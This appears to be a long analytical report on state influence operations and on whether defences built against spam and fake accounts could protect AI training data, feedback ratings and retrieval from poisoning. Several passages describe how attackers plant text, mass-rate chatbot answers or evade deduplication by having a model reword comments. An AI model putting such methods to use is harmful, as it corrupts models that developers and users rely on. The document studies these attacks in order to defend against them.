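The user exposed by Meta's lead wrote articles about African politics, many published under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found no evidence that Godsin existed. The related Facebook Pages attracted little interest, but OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles online, including some on African news sites. Because the articles had reached mainstream media, OpenAI rated the operation a low 4 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6.

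In a second Russian case, a user connected to Rybar, a pro-war Telegram channel with about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six appeared on X from different accounts. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably affected views more than the use of AI did.

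OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of Chinese users. One posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising electricity prices, and probably worked for a private company that had provincial governments as clients. The other criticised American tariffs. Both operations stayed on X and got almost no response, so OpenAI rated their impact as 1, the lowest category.

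Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The institute published an index of national sovereignty that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies, some credited to the wrong author. The related social media posts had few views. Meta adds that the operators also uploaded fake research papers by fictitious authors to real academic repositories.

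In October OpenAI reported on a Russian-run research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the evidence pointed to a group reported to be a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. OpenAI also exposed seven fake journalists that users in Iran had created. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, had published or republished nearly 100 of their articles. The same users' social media comments attracted little attention.

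Operators who failed to attract readers on social media often succeeded in placing text on real websites. Banning their ChatGPT accounts or deleting the Facebook Pages that promoted the articles does not remove the articles themselves. A crawler can copy an article from an African newspaper or a paper from an academic repository without any sign that a foreign government was behind it.

The Chinese status reports also describe a state-linked attack on a feedback channel. The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, who criticizes the Communist Party on X, and provoked him into arguing. They said they then filed thousands of complaints about his answers, hoping that X's automated systems would punish him. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but Hui's account was restricted when its investigators checked in November 2025. The tactic resembles the false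 "not spam" votes that spammers cast to corrupt email filters. It isn't known to have affected any model's training, but it makes a campaign of false ratings against a chatbot more plausible.

### How large the audiences were

Meta often says it removes networks before they build a real audience. The follower counts in its August 2026 report support this for some networks but not others. The table covers the twelve networks for which Meta gives figures.

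| Origin or operator | Main targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (SDA) | EU, Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | Not given |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Armenia and its diaspora | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) | Moldova, US, Ukraine, Africa | 144 | 8,000 | 900 |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | None removed |
| Russia (Burke Institute) | France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 |
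| Russia (some suspected IRA ties) | Europe, Middle East, Africa | 41 | 64,600 | None removed |
| France and Spain | France, francophone Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Israel | Eight countries, for several clients | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran | United States | 35 | Not given | 79,400 |
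| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe, US | 88 | None removed | 500 |

Five of the twelve had more than 60,000 followers on at least one service. The number of accounts removed is a poor guide to reach. The network in France and Spain had about a quarter as many accounts, Pages and groups as the ANO Dialog network aimed at Moldova, but about 23 times as many Page followers. Follower counts are also weak evidence of reach, because the Israeli operation ran its own bots to make its main accounts look popular, and a real follower may not have seen the posts.

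Meta's March report describes a clearer failure, in which a known operator returned and found an audience within months. Meta had reported on Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator with government contracts, in August 2024. A new Ruposters network began early in 2025 and had about 238,000 Page followers when Meta removed it in the last quarter of the year. Meta acknowledges that the network had significant organic reach, meaning that people saw its posts without paid promotion.

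### Costs, gaps and effects

Removals do make more work for operators. The Chinese contractor that OpenAI exposed in June had written a report on how to avoid detection by Facebook. It recommended lifelike personas, backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate. Each of these takes staff time that would otherwise go into posting. The Iranian operators instead accepted worse accounts in return for speed, and a government can afford either approach.

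Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Network takedowns therefore do badly on recovery under the definition of a defence that scales. They may do better on effect, because Doppelgänger's advertisements mostly failed even at high volume. But Meta does not publish the number of attempts or the share that got through, so outsiders cannot check whether the effect held as the abuse grew.

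Meta has counted 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since its reporting began. These numbers depend partly on where investigators looked and how well each country hides its work. China's count is also low partly because Meta counts Spamouflage, which has thousands of accounts, as one network. The reports don't include operations that went undetected.

Two companies could estimate how many they miss with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If Meta finds $n_1$ of the operations that use both companies' services, OpenAI finds $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the total is roughly

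$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If Meta found 20 operations, OpenAI found 10, and five appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, of which the companies had found 25. The method requires the two searches to be independent, but the companies share leads. Each would have to record what it had found before hearing from the other, and the companies do not publish such records.

The companies also have an interest in how the results look. Meta benefits from appearing to be in control of its services. OpenAI's June report describes an operation that partly targeted OpenAI itself, and it presents American AI as a democratic cause. Outsiders can often check the posts and web addresses, and a company's interest doesn't make its findings false. But the companies choose which cases to describe, and they seldom measure whether an operation changed opinions or whether removing it reversed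 the change.

Researchers at Meta studied what happened after the company removed six hate-based organisations from Facebook. According to Rosen, the people closest to the groups showed signs of a backlash at first, but over time they engaged less with the network and with hateful content. This suggests that removing a whole network can have lasting effects on its audience. State operations may respond differently, because their paid staff do not lose interest when the audience disappears.

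### Wikipedia

Wikipedia relies mainly on volunteers to keep out organised manipulation. Volunteer administrators can block editors, protect pages and delete articles, so a group that controls enough administrators can control a language edition. This is a more serious problem for AI training than a single false edit, because the group can keep its text in place for years. The timed edits that Carlini and colleagues described have to reach a copy of Wikipedia before an editor removes them.

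In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, banned seven editors associated with a group called Wikimedians of Mainland China and removed the administrator rights of 12 others. The foundation said that members of the group had threatened other editors and that some editors had suffered physical harm. It also worried about infiltration of positions with access to users' personal data. Earlier that year, editors in Hong Kong had reported threats to denounce them to the police under the city's national security law.

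The foundation did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the group. China had blocked Wikipedia, so mainland editors needed special software to reach it, but nationalist volunteers could have organised themselves without instructions. Either way, a model trained on the articles would learn from the same edits. Some of the banned editors later helped to start Qiuwen Baike, a separate encyclopedia that follows Chinese law and reuses much of Chinese Wikipedia's text. Crawlers may copy that site too.

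Croatian Wikipedia is the clearest example of a long capture. An expert commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded in 2021 that a group of nationalist editors had controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020. They played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and drove out editors who objected. Croatian newspapers exposed the problem in 2013, and the education minister warned students not to use the site. The group still kept control for another seven years, until volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects voted to ban its most prominent administrator.

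No government is known to have run that group, which makes the case more worrying. A few volunteers did this without a budget, in a language with millions of speakers, and public exposure alone did not stop them. A state could try the same in a smaller language, where fewer independent editors would resist and Wikipedia may make up more of the reliable text available. Any developer who copied Croatian Wikipedia during those years would have collected the group's version of history from a source that filters usually treat as reliable.

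### Insiders at platforms

Foreign governments can also recruit a platform's employees, and removing fake accounts does not stop them. In 2019 American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of spying for Saudi Arabia. They alleged that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including some that belonged to critics of the Saudi government. They also alleged that Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with Middle Eastern media, accepted a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars from a Saudi official.

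Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him about his access, and has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of other crimes. Both men's accounts gave them access that an outsider would have had to steal.

The Saudi case involved reading data rather than changing it, but a Chinese case comes closer to manipulation. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged a China-based executive of an American telecommunications company with disrupting video meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI cites a later American allegation that Chinese officers had recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company.

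An insider with the right access at an AI developer could delete a domain from a blocklist, approve a dubious dataset or mark a group of suspicious ratings as genuine. Such a change might leave only a routine log entry. Twitter's logs eventually showed which accounts Alzabarah had opened, but only after months of access. Meta now uses an AI agent to help check whether employees have a valid reason for opening sensitive data. It has not said how many improper requests the agent catches, and checks on opening data may not cover changes to it.

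### Cuts between 2023 and 2026

Outsiders have lost much of the access that let them check the platforms' work. Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to see which posts were spreading, and replaced it with a library for approved researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed many of the networks that Facebook and Twitter removed, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations.

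The American government closed several of its own units that worked on foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it, and the department abolished the successor office four months later. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That August the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' office for this work. Officials argued that such units wasted money or had encouraged the censorship of Americans. The closures reduced the supply of leads such as the FBI tip that started the Peace Data investigation.

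Meta publishes threat reports less often than it used to. Its list of threat disclosures, which includes reports on hackers as well as influence operations, has 19 entries for 2021 and three for 2025. The newer reports are longer and each cover many cases, so the amount of information has fallen less than the number of reports. But Meta moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reports in December 2025, which can delay the release of a network's web addresses by months. A developer who uses the published addresses to filter a monthly crawl would miss some of the network's pages in the meantime.

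Platforms and governments continue much of their work against state influence operations. Meta still removes networks, shares indicators and reports to the EU under the EU's disinformation code. In that reporting, Meta described an operation in Poland and Belarus that it had stopped in late 2025. OpenAI published findings in February, June, August and October 2026. The French agency Viginum, which exposed the Pravda network, still investigates foreign operations. Vetted researchers can study Meta's archive of removed posts, but it contains only what Meta has already found. To find operations that Meta has missed, they need access to posts that are still online.

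## What measurements of the spam trade show about defences

Platforms publish what they removed but seldom how much they missed or what a removal cost the attacker. Researchers have measured some of this for spam by joining a spam network, buying pills from the shops it advertised and ordering fake accounts by the thousand. Their results help distinguish defences that work only against people who need to make money from those that also hinder a government.

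### What a spam email earned

Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight machines in the layer that relayed these orders. They changed the links in the outgoing emails to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites, then counted how many people reached each stage. Of the three campaigns they studied, one advertised an online pharmacy, and the other two, disguised as a postcard and an April Fool's joke, tried to get people to install Storm itself.

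| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign made about one sale for every 12 million emails, and its 28 orders totalled $2,731.88. The team handled only about 1.5 per cent of the botnet's traffic, so they estimate that the whole campaign could have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

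Spam pays if

$$q\,m > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that an email leads to a sale, $m$ is the spammer's share of the sale and $c$ is the cost of sending the email. An online pharmacy typically paid the spammer up to half of the price, which in this case was about $49 a sale. That works out at roughly $4 per million emails, while hiring someone else's botnet cost a little under $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy on their own account, since nobody paying the market rate could have made a profit. They also infer that margins were thin enough for a new defence to hurt. These are inferences from 28 sales in one campaign, and the team warns against using its rates for any other.

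Filters were one reason for the low response. In the team's test accounts, fewer than 7 in 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 19 times as many as Gmail. Sending machines were also blacklisted quickly. Of those added to a major blacklist after they started sending, half were added within an hour and a half.

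Spammers adapted by varying their wording, infecting more computers and sending more email, but the large providers' filters have kept working. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the true rate were exactly 99.9 per cent, about 15 million messages a day would still get through, spread over more than a billion users. The cost of a filter also grows much more slowly than the volume of spam, because one system serves every user. Filtering at the largest email services therefore scales by all three tests, though the recent figures are Google's own.

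Thin profit margins would not stop a government. At $80 per million, a $10 million budget would have paid for 125 billion emails in 2008, roughly the world's daily output of spam at the time. Spam filters would still have blocked most of them, regardless of who sent them.

### Cutting off the banks

To make a sale, spammers need not only email but also a domain name, a web host, a supplier of goods and a bank that will accept card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the link in this chain that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and bought medicines, imitation watches and software from them.

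Domains and hosting were poor targets for defenders. The Russian registrar NauNet had sold almost 40 per cent of the domains, but a spammer who lost an account with one registrar could go to hundreds of others, and many domains cost less than a dollar in bulk. Banks were better targets. The researchers obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks, and three of those banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam. A shop that lost its bank would have to find another willing to take the risk and then wait days or longer for approval.

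Companies whose products the shops were copying soon tested this idea. They bought from the shops, identified the bank behind each payment and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. Meanwhile, some of the researchers continued their own purchases, completing 429 from 40 sales programmes over about two years. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days.

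The next purchase after an account closed is the better test of recovery. In 43 of the 48 cases where an account closed after a complaint, that purchase failed or went through a different bank. The same happened in 118 of the 185 cases where an account closed without a known complaint. Complaints hit software sellers hardest, because one large manufacturer pursued every new account they opened. One seller wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software.

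Pharmacies were more resilient. Some began asking new customers for photo identification or a prescription to keep out investigators, but this also drove away many real customers. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones so that the brand's owner had no grounds for complaint. Many deliberately miscoded the type of goods in their payment records. About 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code in 2010, but only about 30 per cent did by mid-2012.

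The cost of the intervention doesn't rise in step with the volume of spam. A spammer can double the number of emails in an afternoon, but the shop still needs only a few bank accounts, so the complainants don't need to make twice as many test purchases. The effect lasted as long as somebody kept complaining. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, reports that services that knock websites offline for a fee also suffered when they could not take payments.

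A ministry that publishes false articles has no merchant account, so cutting off payments could affect it only indirectly, by putting the people who sell it fake accounts out of business.

### Buying accounts by the thousand

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission. They bought 121,027 accounts at a median price of four cents each. Sellers filled 90 per cent of orders within three days, and some stocked accounts that were already months old, because Twitter was slower to suspend those.

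The sellers registered accounts with software that left patterns. For example, more than half of one seller's accounts had screen names that combined the invented user's first name with random characters, and another seller's program completed the registration form in a second or less. The team used such patterns to build a classifier, ran it on every account registered in the previous year, and found several million that appeared to come from the same sellers. In normal months, these sellers had registered 10 to 20 per cent of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

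Twitter then suspended an estimated 95 per cent of the sellers' accounts. The team immediately placed new orders, and 90 per cent of the 14,067 accounts that arrived were already suspended. "All of the stock got suspended," one seller replied when asked for replacements. Two weeks later, only 54 per cent of a further 6,879 accounts were suspended on arrival.

The sellers did not noticeably raise their prices, but the list price hides the effect on buyers. If an account costs $p$ and a share $s$ of accounts don't work, each working account costs

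$$\frac{p}{1-s}$$

At four cents an account, each working account cost buyers 40 cents just after the suspension and about 9 cents two weeks later, though sellers who replaced dead accounts would have borne some of this cost. The operation was very effective and needed few resources for its size, since one classifier dealt with millions of accounts. But much of its effect faded within two weeks, so it fails the test on recovery. Thomas and colleagues had expected sellers to change their software, and they recommended checking accounts at registration instead of clearing them out afterwards.

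Requiring a phone number raises the price of an account for longer. The same sellers charged about 10 cents for a Facebook account without a verified number and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with it. But this requirement also becomes less effective if nobody maintains it. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) describes the purchase of 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months. Prices across the market fell by 30 to 40 per cent after sellers discovered that they could get numbers from free internet telephone services. The fall lasted until Google penalised the carriers whose numbers sellers abused most often. Google did not have to find each account to do this, so the work did not grow with the number of accounts.

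### Prices since 2025

Most platforms now ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, and a separate trade has developed to supply them. The sellers of these codes run SIM farms, racks of equipment that hold large numbers of SIM cards. In December 2025, University of Cambridge researchers launched an index of the sellers' prices, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced in the journal *Science*. The index tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 sellers and took prices from five that publish both price and stock, according to beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*.

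Verifying a fake account typically costs about 50 cents, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, and the cheapest verifications cost 8 cents (Min 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*). Prices are much higher where SIM cards are expensive or tightly regulated, such as Australia (about $3) and Japan (about $5). An American number costs about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X, so a company's own checks can raise the price as much as a country's laws can.

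The office imagined earlier, which wanted 5,000 accounts to vote down answers about a massacre, would pay $400 for verification at the lowest price, $2,500 at the typical price and $25,000 in Japan. All three are small sums for a state. The total would grow if the platform kept closing the accounts and the office had to replace them. The index doesn't include that expense, because it measures the price of verifying an account and not how long the account lasts.

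NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has measured how long bought social media activity lasts. In 2019 it paid mostly Russian sellers €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers on the main social networks. Four weeks later, about four fifths of this activity was still online. The centre also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95 per cent were still active three weeks later.

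According to the Cambridge index, the centre's 2022/2023 report found that €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A like cost a tenth of a cent and a comment five cents. The difference matters for poisoning because a thumbs up on a chatbot's answer resembles a like, whereas a planted comment has to contain text. Language models have probably narrowed the gap since then by making text cheaper to produce.

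### Proving who sent an email

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so a spammer could send mail that appeared to come from someone's bank. Three standards now add such checks. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM lets those servers add a cryptographic signature. DMARC lets the owner ask other services to reject or set aside mail that fails these checks, or whose visible address doesn't match the domain that passed them.

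For years many organisations did not use the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Since February 2024 Gmail has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its users. These bulk senders must also offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 per cent. Google later said that its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent.

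That is a large effect on unauthenticated mail, but spam can be authenticated too. A spammer can register a domain, sign every message correctly and pass all three checks, and spammers were among the early users of SPF. Authentication still helps because each message now counts towards the reputation of a domain that somebody had to register. A spammer can no longer use a bank's reputation and has to build a new one after each block. Complaints help to determine that reputation, which is why spammers have tried to distort Gmail's feedback with false reports.

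Checking a signature takes almost no computing power, so the defence remains practical however much mail arrives. How easily a blocked attacker recovers depends on which address they need. An attacker who must send from a particular organisation's address can get round a strictly enforced policy only by breaking into that organisation's systems, while one who can use any address can buy another domain for a few dollars.

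A North Korean case shows that this can constrain a government. In May 2024 American agencies warned that Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean intelligence, was sending emails in the names of real journalists and academics. The group exploited organisations that had no DMARC policy or had not set theirs to request the rejection of failed messages. It evidently preferred those domains, and organisations could stop it from using their addresses by changing a line in their settings. The group could still use a lookalike domain, but a careful reader might notice it.

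### Accounts that act in step

An attacker who controls many accounts usually wants them to do the same thing. Ten thousand accounts that all follow one page within an hour are suspicious even if each looks normal by itself. Cao, Yang and colleagues built SynchroTrap, a detector based on this principle, and in 2014 described its use at Facebook and Instagram.

SynchroTrap records each action together with its time and its target, such as the page that an account liked or the internet address it used. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same target and happen close together in time. The similarity of the accounts is

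$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two accounts' sets of actions, the top counts matched actions and the bottom counts all of them. Accounts that do everything together score 1 and unrelated accounts score close to 0. The program links pairs that score above a threshold and reports the large groups that result. In one month it found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts, and in the samples that Facebook's staff checked, more than 99 per cent were malicious.

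An attacker can escape SynchroTrap by spreading actions over more time, more targets or more internet addresses. Slower accounts do less work, so the attacker needs more of them, and extra addresses cost money. The attacker can't always vary the target, because a customer who has paid for followers wants them all on one page. SynchroTrap therefore limits how much each account can do even when it fails to catch the account, whether a spammer or a state is running it.

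Facebook later added a system called Deep Entity Classification, which Xu, Goossen and colleagues described in 2021. It judges an account partly by the accounts, groups and pages connected to it, using signals such as the age of its friends' accounts and the number of requests they send. A faker can choose a profile photograph but has little control over how thousands of strangers behave. The system learns first from many rough automatic labels and then from a small number of careful human ones. Facebook estimated that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27 per cent beyond what earlier methods had achieved. That figure is more impressive than it may look, because every other system had missed these accounts.

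Facebook also estimates how many fake accounts it has failed to remove, based on human review of a sample of active users. Reports on influence operations lack this sort of figure. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook removed 583 million fake accounts and estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of monthly users were fake. A year later, it removed 2.2 billion in a quarter and estimated that about 5 per cent of monthly users were fake. In early 2025, it removed about 1 billion and estimated the remaining share at about 3 per cent.

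Removals of fake accounts rose almost fourfold in a year, while the remaining share rose by one or two percentage points and later fell back. The defence therefore mostly held against a large increase in attempts. The cost of running it cannot have grown in proportion, because software blocks most of these accounts at registration or within minutes. This is some of the best evidence that any defence against fake accounts scales.

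The estimate that three per cent of Facebook's roughly three billion monthly users are fake is of limited use for judging defences against states. Three per cent is about 90 million accounts, and the influence operations that Meta reports often use fewer than a hundred, so one more operation would barely change the estimate. The estimate also depends on reviewers recognising fakes. They would probably spot a spam account without friends, but they might pass a carefully maintained "journalist" account run by an intelligence service.

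### Links and mass-produced pages

For search engines, the equivalent of a fake account is a link made only to raise a page's ranking. Google became successful by treating a link to a page as a sign of its quality, so people who wanted to rank highly began to buy links, build sites that existed only to link to one another, and leave links in strangers' comment sections. In 2005 Google and other companies introduced "nofollow", a label that site owners can add to a link to stop it from counting. Many blogs applied it to all comments, but spammers kept posting, partly because including the blogs where their links didn't count took no extra effort.

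Google later turned to detecting spam directly. A 2012 update called Penguin lowered the rank of sites that relied on artificial links. Since December 2022, Google has used SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, to identify sites that buy or sell links and to cancel the links' effect. Google said SpamBrain caught 200 times as many spam sites in 2022 as when it started in 2018. Like any count of removals, that number is poor evidence that search results contained less spam.

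In March 2024 Google extended its spam rules to cover pages produced in bulk to manipulate rankings, whether written by people or machines, and expired domains bought for their reputation. It later reported 45 per cent less low-quality, unoriginal content in its results. That figure describes what users see, but Google has not published how it measured the reduction.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained links that earn the publisher a commission, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Google's updates removed some spam, but the improvement was often temporary. The study covers one of the most lucrative kinds of search and ended before the March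 2024 changes. Within those limits, it suggests that link-spam defences meet the cost criterion because they are automatic, but do poorly on recovery when a high ranking is very profitable.

A low search rank can put a commercial site out of business, and it helps keep a planted page away from a chatbot that searches through Google. But Common Crawl doesn't use Google's rankings to choose which pages to copy, and marking a link in a comment "nofollow" doesn't change the comment's text.

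### When a state buys from the same sellers

Closing the bank account of a shop that advertises through spam works by removing profit, which a state doesn't need. Phone checks, sender authentication and the detection of accounts that act together make it harder to pose as somebody else or as many people, which a state needs to do as much as a spammer does. Filtering and ranking remove the spammer's income by removing the audience. They also hinder a state that is trying to persuade people, but not one that only wants a crawler to copy the page.

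If this division is right, we would expect states to be indifferent to the first group of defences but to spend money and effort getting round the second. Several known operations did this by buying from the same suppliers as ordinary criminals.

The Internet Research Agency needed PayPal accounts in American names to pay for some of its activities. PayPal checks new users against a bank account, so people working for the agency obtained stolen identities and bank account numbers. In February 2018 a Californian, Richard Pinedo, pleaded guilty to identity fraud for selling such numbers online, including to people charged over the Russian campaign, though he said he did not know who they were. PayPal's check did not stop the operation, but it forced a well-funded organisation to deal with a petty criminal, and the purchases left records that prosecutors could use.

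China's campaign against the Hong Kong protests of 2019 relied on second-hand accounts. Twitter disclosed 936 accounts that it attributed to the operation and said it had suspended about 200,000 more before they became very active. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that many of the disclosed accounts had previously posted spam or marketing in other languages, such as Indonesian and Portuguese. The operators had probably bought them cheaply, and their history made them easy to recognise. Spamouflage had a similar problem with the Pages it acquired, which came with the wrong followers.

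After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets that drowned out protesters' discussions, though nobody has proved who was behind them. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson traced the accounts to a pool of about 975,000 with the same registration patterns, which suggests that a commercial seller had created them. Many of the machines involved were already on a blacklist for email spam. Twitter's filters caught only about half of the political spam, but a search sorted by relevance returned 53 per cent fewer of these tweets than one sorted by time.

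Customers pay more for higher-quality accounts. In May 2021 a branch of the Shanghai police advertised for a contractor to supply and maintain accounts on foreign social networks, according to documents that *The New York Times* published that December. The police wanted accounts that would last for some time and already had followers. These requirements are consistent with detection having made the cheapest accounts useless, although the advertisement does not include a reason for them.

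A state can also avoid the sellers and make its own accounts. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X. It said an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had helped develop the network and an officer of Russia's security service had later run it. The operators had bought two domain names and set up their own email servers, so they could create as many addresses as they needed to register accounts. This saved them at most a few cents per address, but it gave all their accounts an obvious connection, and anyone who learned of the two domains could use them to find the accounts.

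Phone checks have a similar gap. A SIM farm in Japan has to pay for its cards and get past the country's registration rules, but a government that controls a mobile operator could issue itself a million numbers. The platform would see many new users from one carrier in one country, most of them claiming to live somewhere else. It could treat that carrier's numbers as suspect, as Google did in 2014, though this would inconvenience the carrier's real customers.

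## Defences tested on training data, feedback and retrieval

Platforms and email services defend themselves largely by controlling accounts. An AI developer can do the same for ratings, but crawled web pages don't come with accounts, so the developer has to judge them by their address, text or history. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few against an opponent trying to evade them.

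### Source lists and topic filters

The simplest defence is to leave out suspect sites. The Latvian company Tilde went further and removed whole subjects from the training data for its open model, TildeOpen. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages. Most of the text came from existing web collections, including CulturaX and FineWeb 2, in which other researchers have found state-written articles.

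The team reviewed the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and blocked unsafe or low-quality ones. It also used blacklists of domains linked to propaganda, many of them banned in the EU through the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team sorted it into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, or nearly 4 per cent of the training text.

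A topic filter can catch propaganda that an unlisted site has copied, which matters because most Chinese state wording on the web appears outside known government and news sites. It is also cheap because a program does the sorting. But Tilde applied it only to Russian text. If the Pravda network translated an article into Estonian, only the blacklists and general quality rules could keep it out of the training data.

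Bergmanis and colleagues compare the model with competing models on five benchmarks, which test grammar, reading and general knowledge. These benchmarks don't measure whether the filter changed what the model writes about Ukraine. A developer could test this by training two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, and asking both about the war.

### Lost evidence and political censorship

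A filter that works by subject cannot distinguish Russian state television from Russians who oppose the war, because exiled journalists and historians of Stalin's terror also write about geopolitics. The LGBT clusters are the most awkward case, since deleting them to remove hostile propaganda also removes what gay Russians have written about themselves. This adds to censorship in Russia, where the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist in 2023 and publishers have cut LGBT material from books.

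Lists of sites have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose what goes on them. In December 2022 the Latvian regulator revoked the licence of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel in exile that opposed the invasion, after deciding that it threatened national security. A government could also pressure developers by demanding neutral AI. American policy already requires federal bodies to develop AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and officials could apply those words to sources they dislike.

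State media is also evidence of what a government has claimed. A model trained without a defence ministry's announcements will struggle to explain what the ministry said or when its story changed. Blocking RT may make a model less likely to repeat RT's claims, but also less able to recognise them when they appear elsewhere.

These are good reasons to block narrowly, but not to admit everything. Developers already discard most of the web for being repetitive or badly written, and nobody has a right to a place in a training corpus. Conduct is probably the better test, as in Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Developers can exclude a site that hides who runs it, or a network that copies one article onto dozens of domains, without judging its opinions. Excluding the Pravda sites loses little, since the outlets they copy remain available. For an openly state-run agency, a developer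 could instead keep the articles but limit their number and label their source.

Labelling training text with its source seems practical. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text during most of pretraining. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched one trained without the addresses, using a third less data. The experiment tested training efficiency, not whether labels stop a model from adopting a state's claims. Publishing the list of blocked sites, with reasons and a way to appeal, would let outsiders find mistakes, but it would also show propagandists which domains to abandon.

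### Duplicates and quality scores

TildeOpen's developers removed repeated lines and then ran a program that breaks each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences. The program counts a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences have appeared before, and it removes a document if more than half of it consists of duplicate paragraphs. This catches lightly edited articles, but not translations or thorough paraphrases.

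The team had too much English text to run this program on, so it relied on the deduplication already done on the original collections. It processed each French and German collection separately, which could leave copies of the same article in different collections. These limits come from the team's tools, since the Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates from a far larger crawl.

Deduplicating whole documents did not affect the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, because each comment appeared under a different article. Removing repeated lines would work better against that attack, because it could catch one sentence pasted under a thousand articles. An attacker could evade this by having a language model reword every comment, which costs very little.

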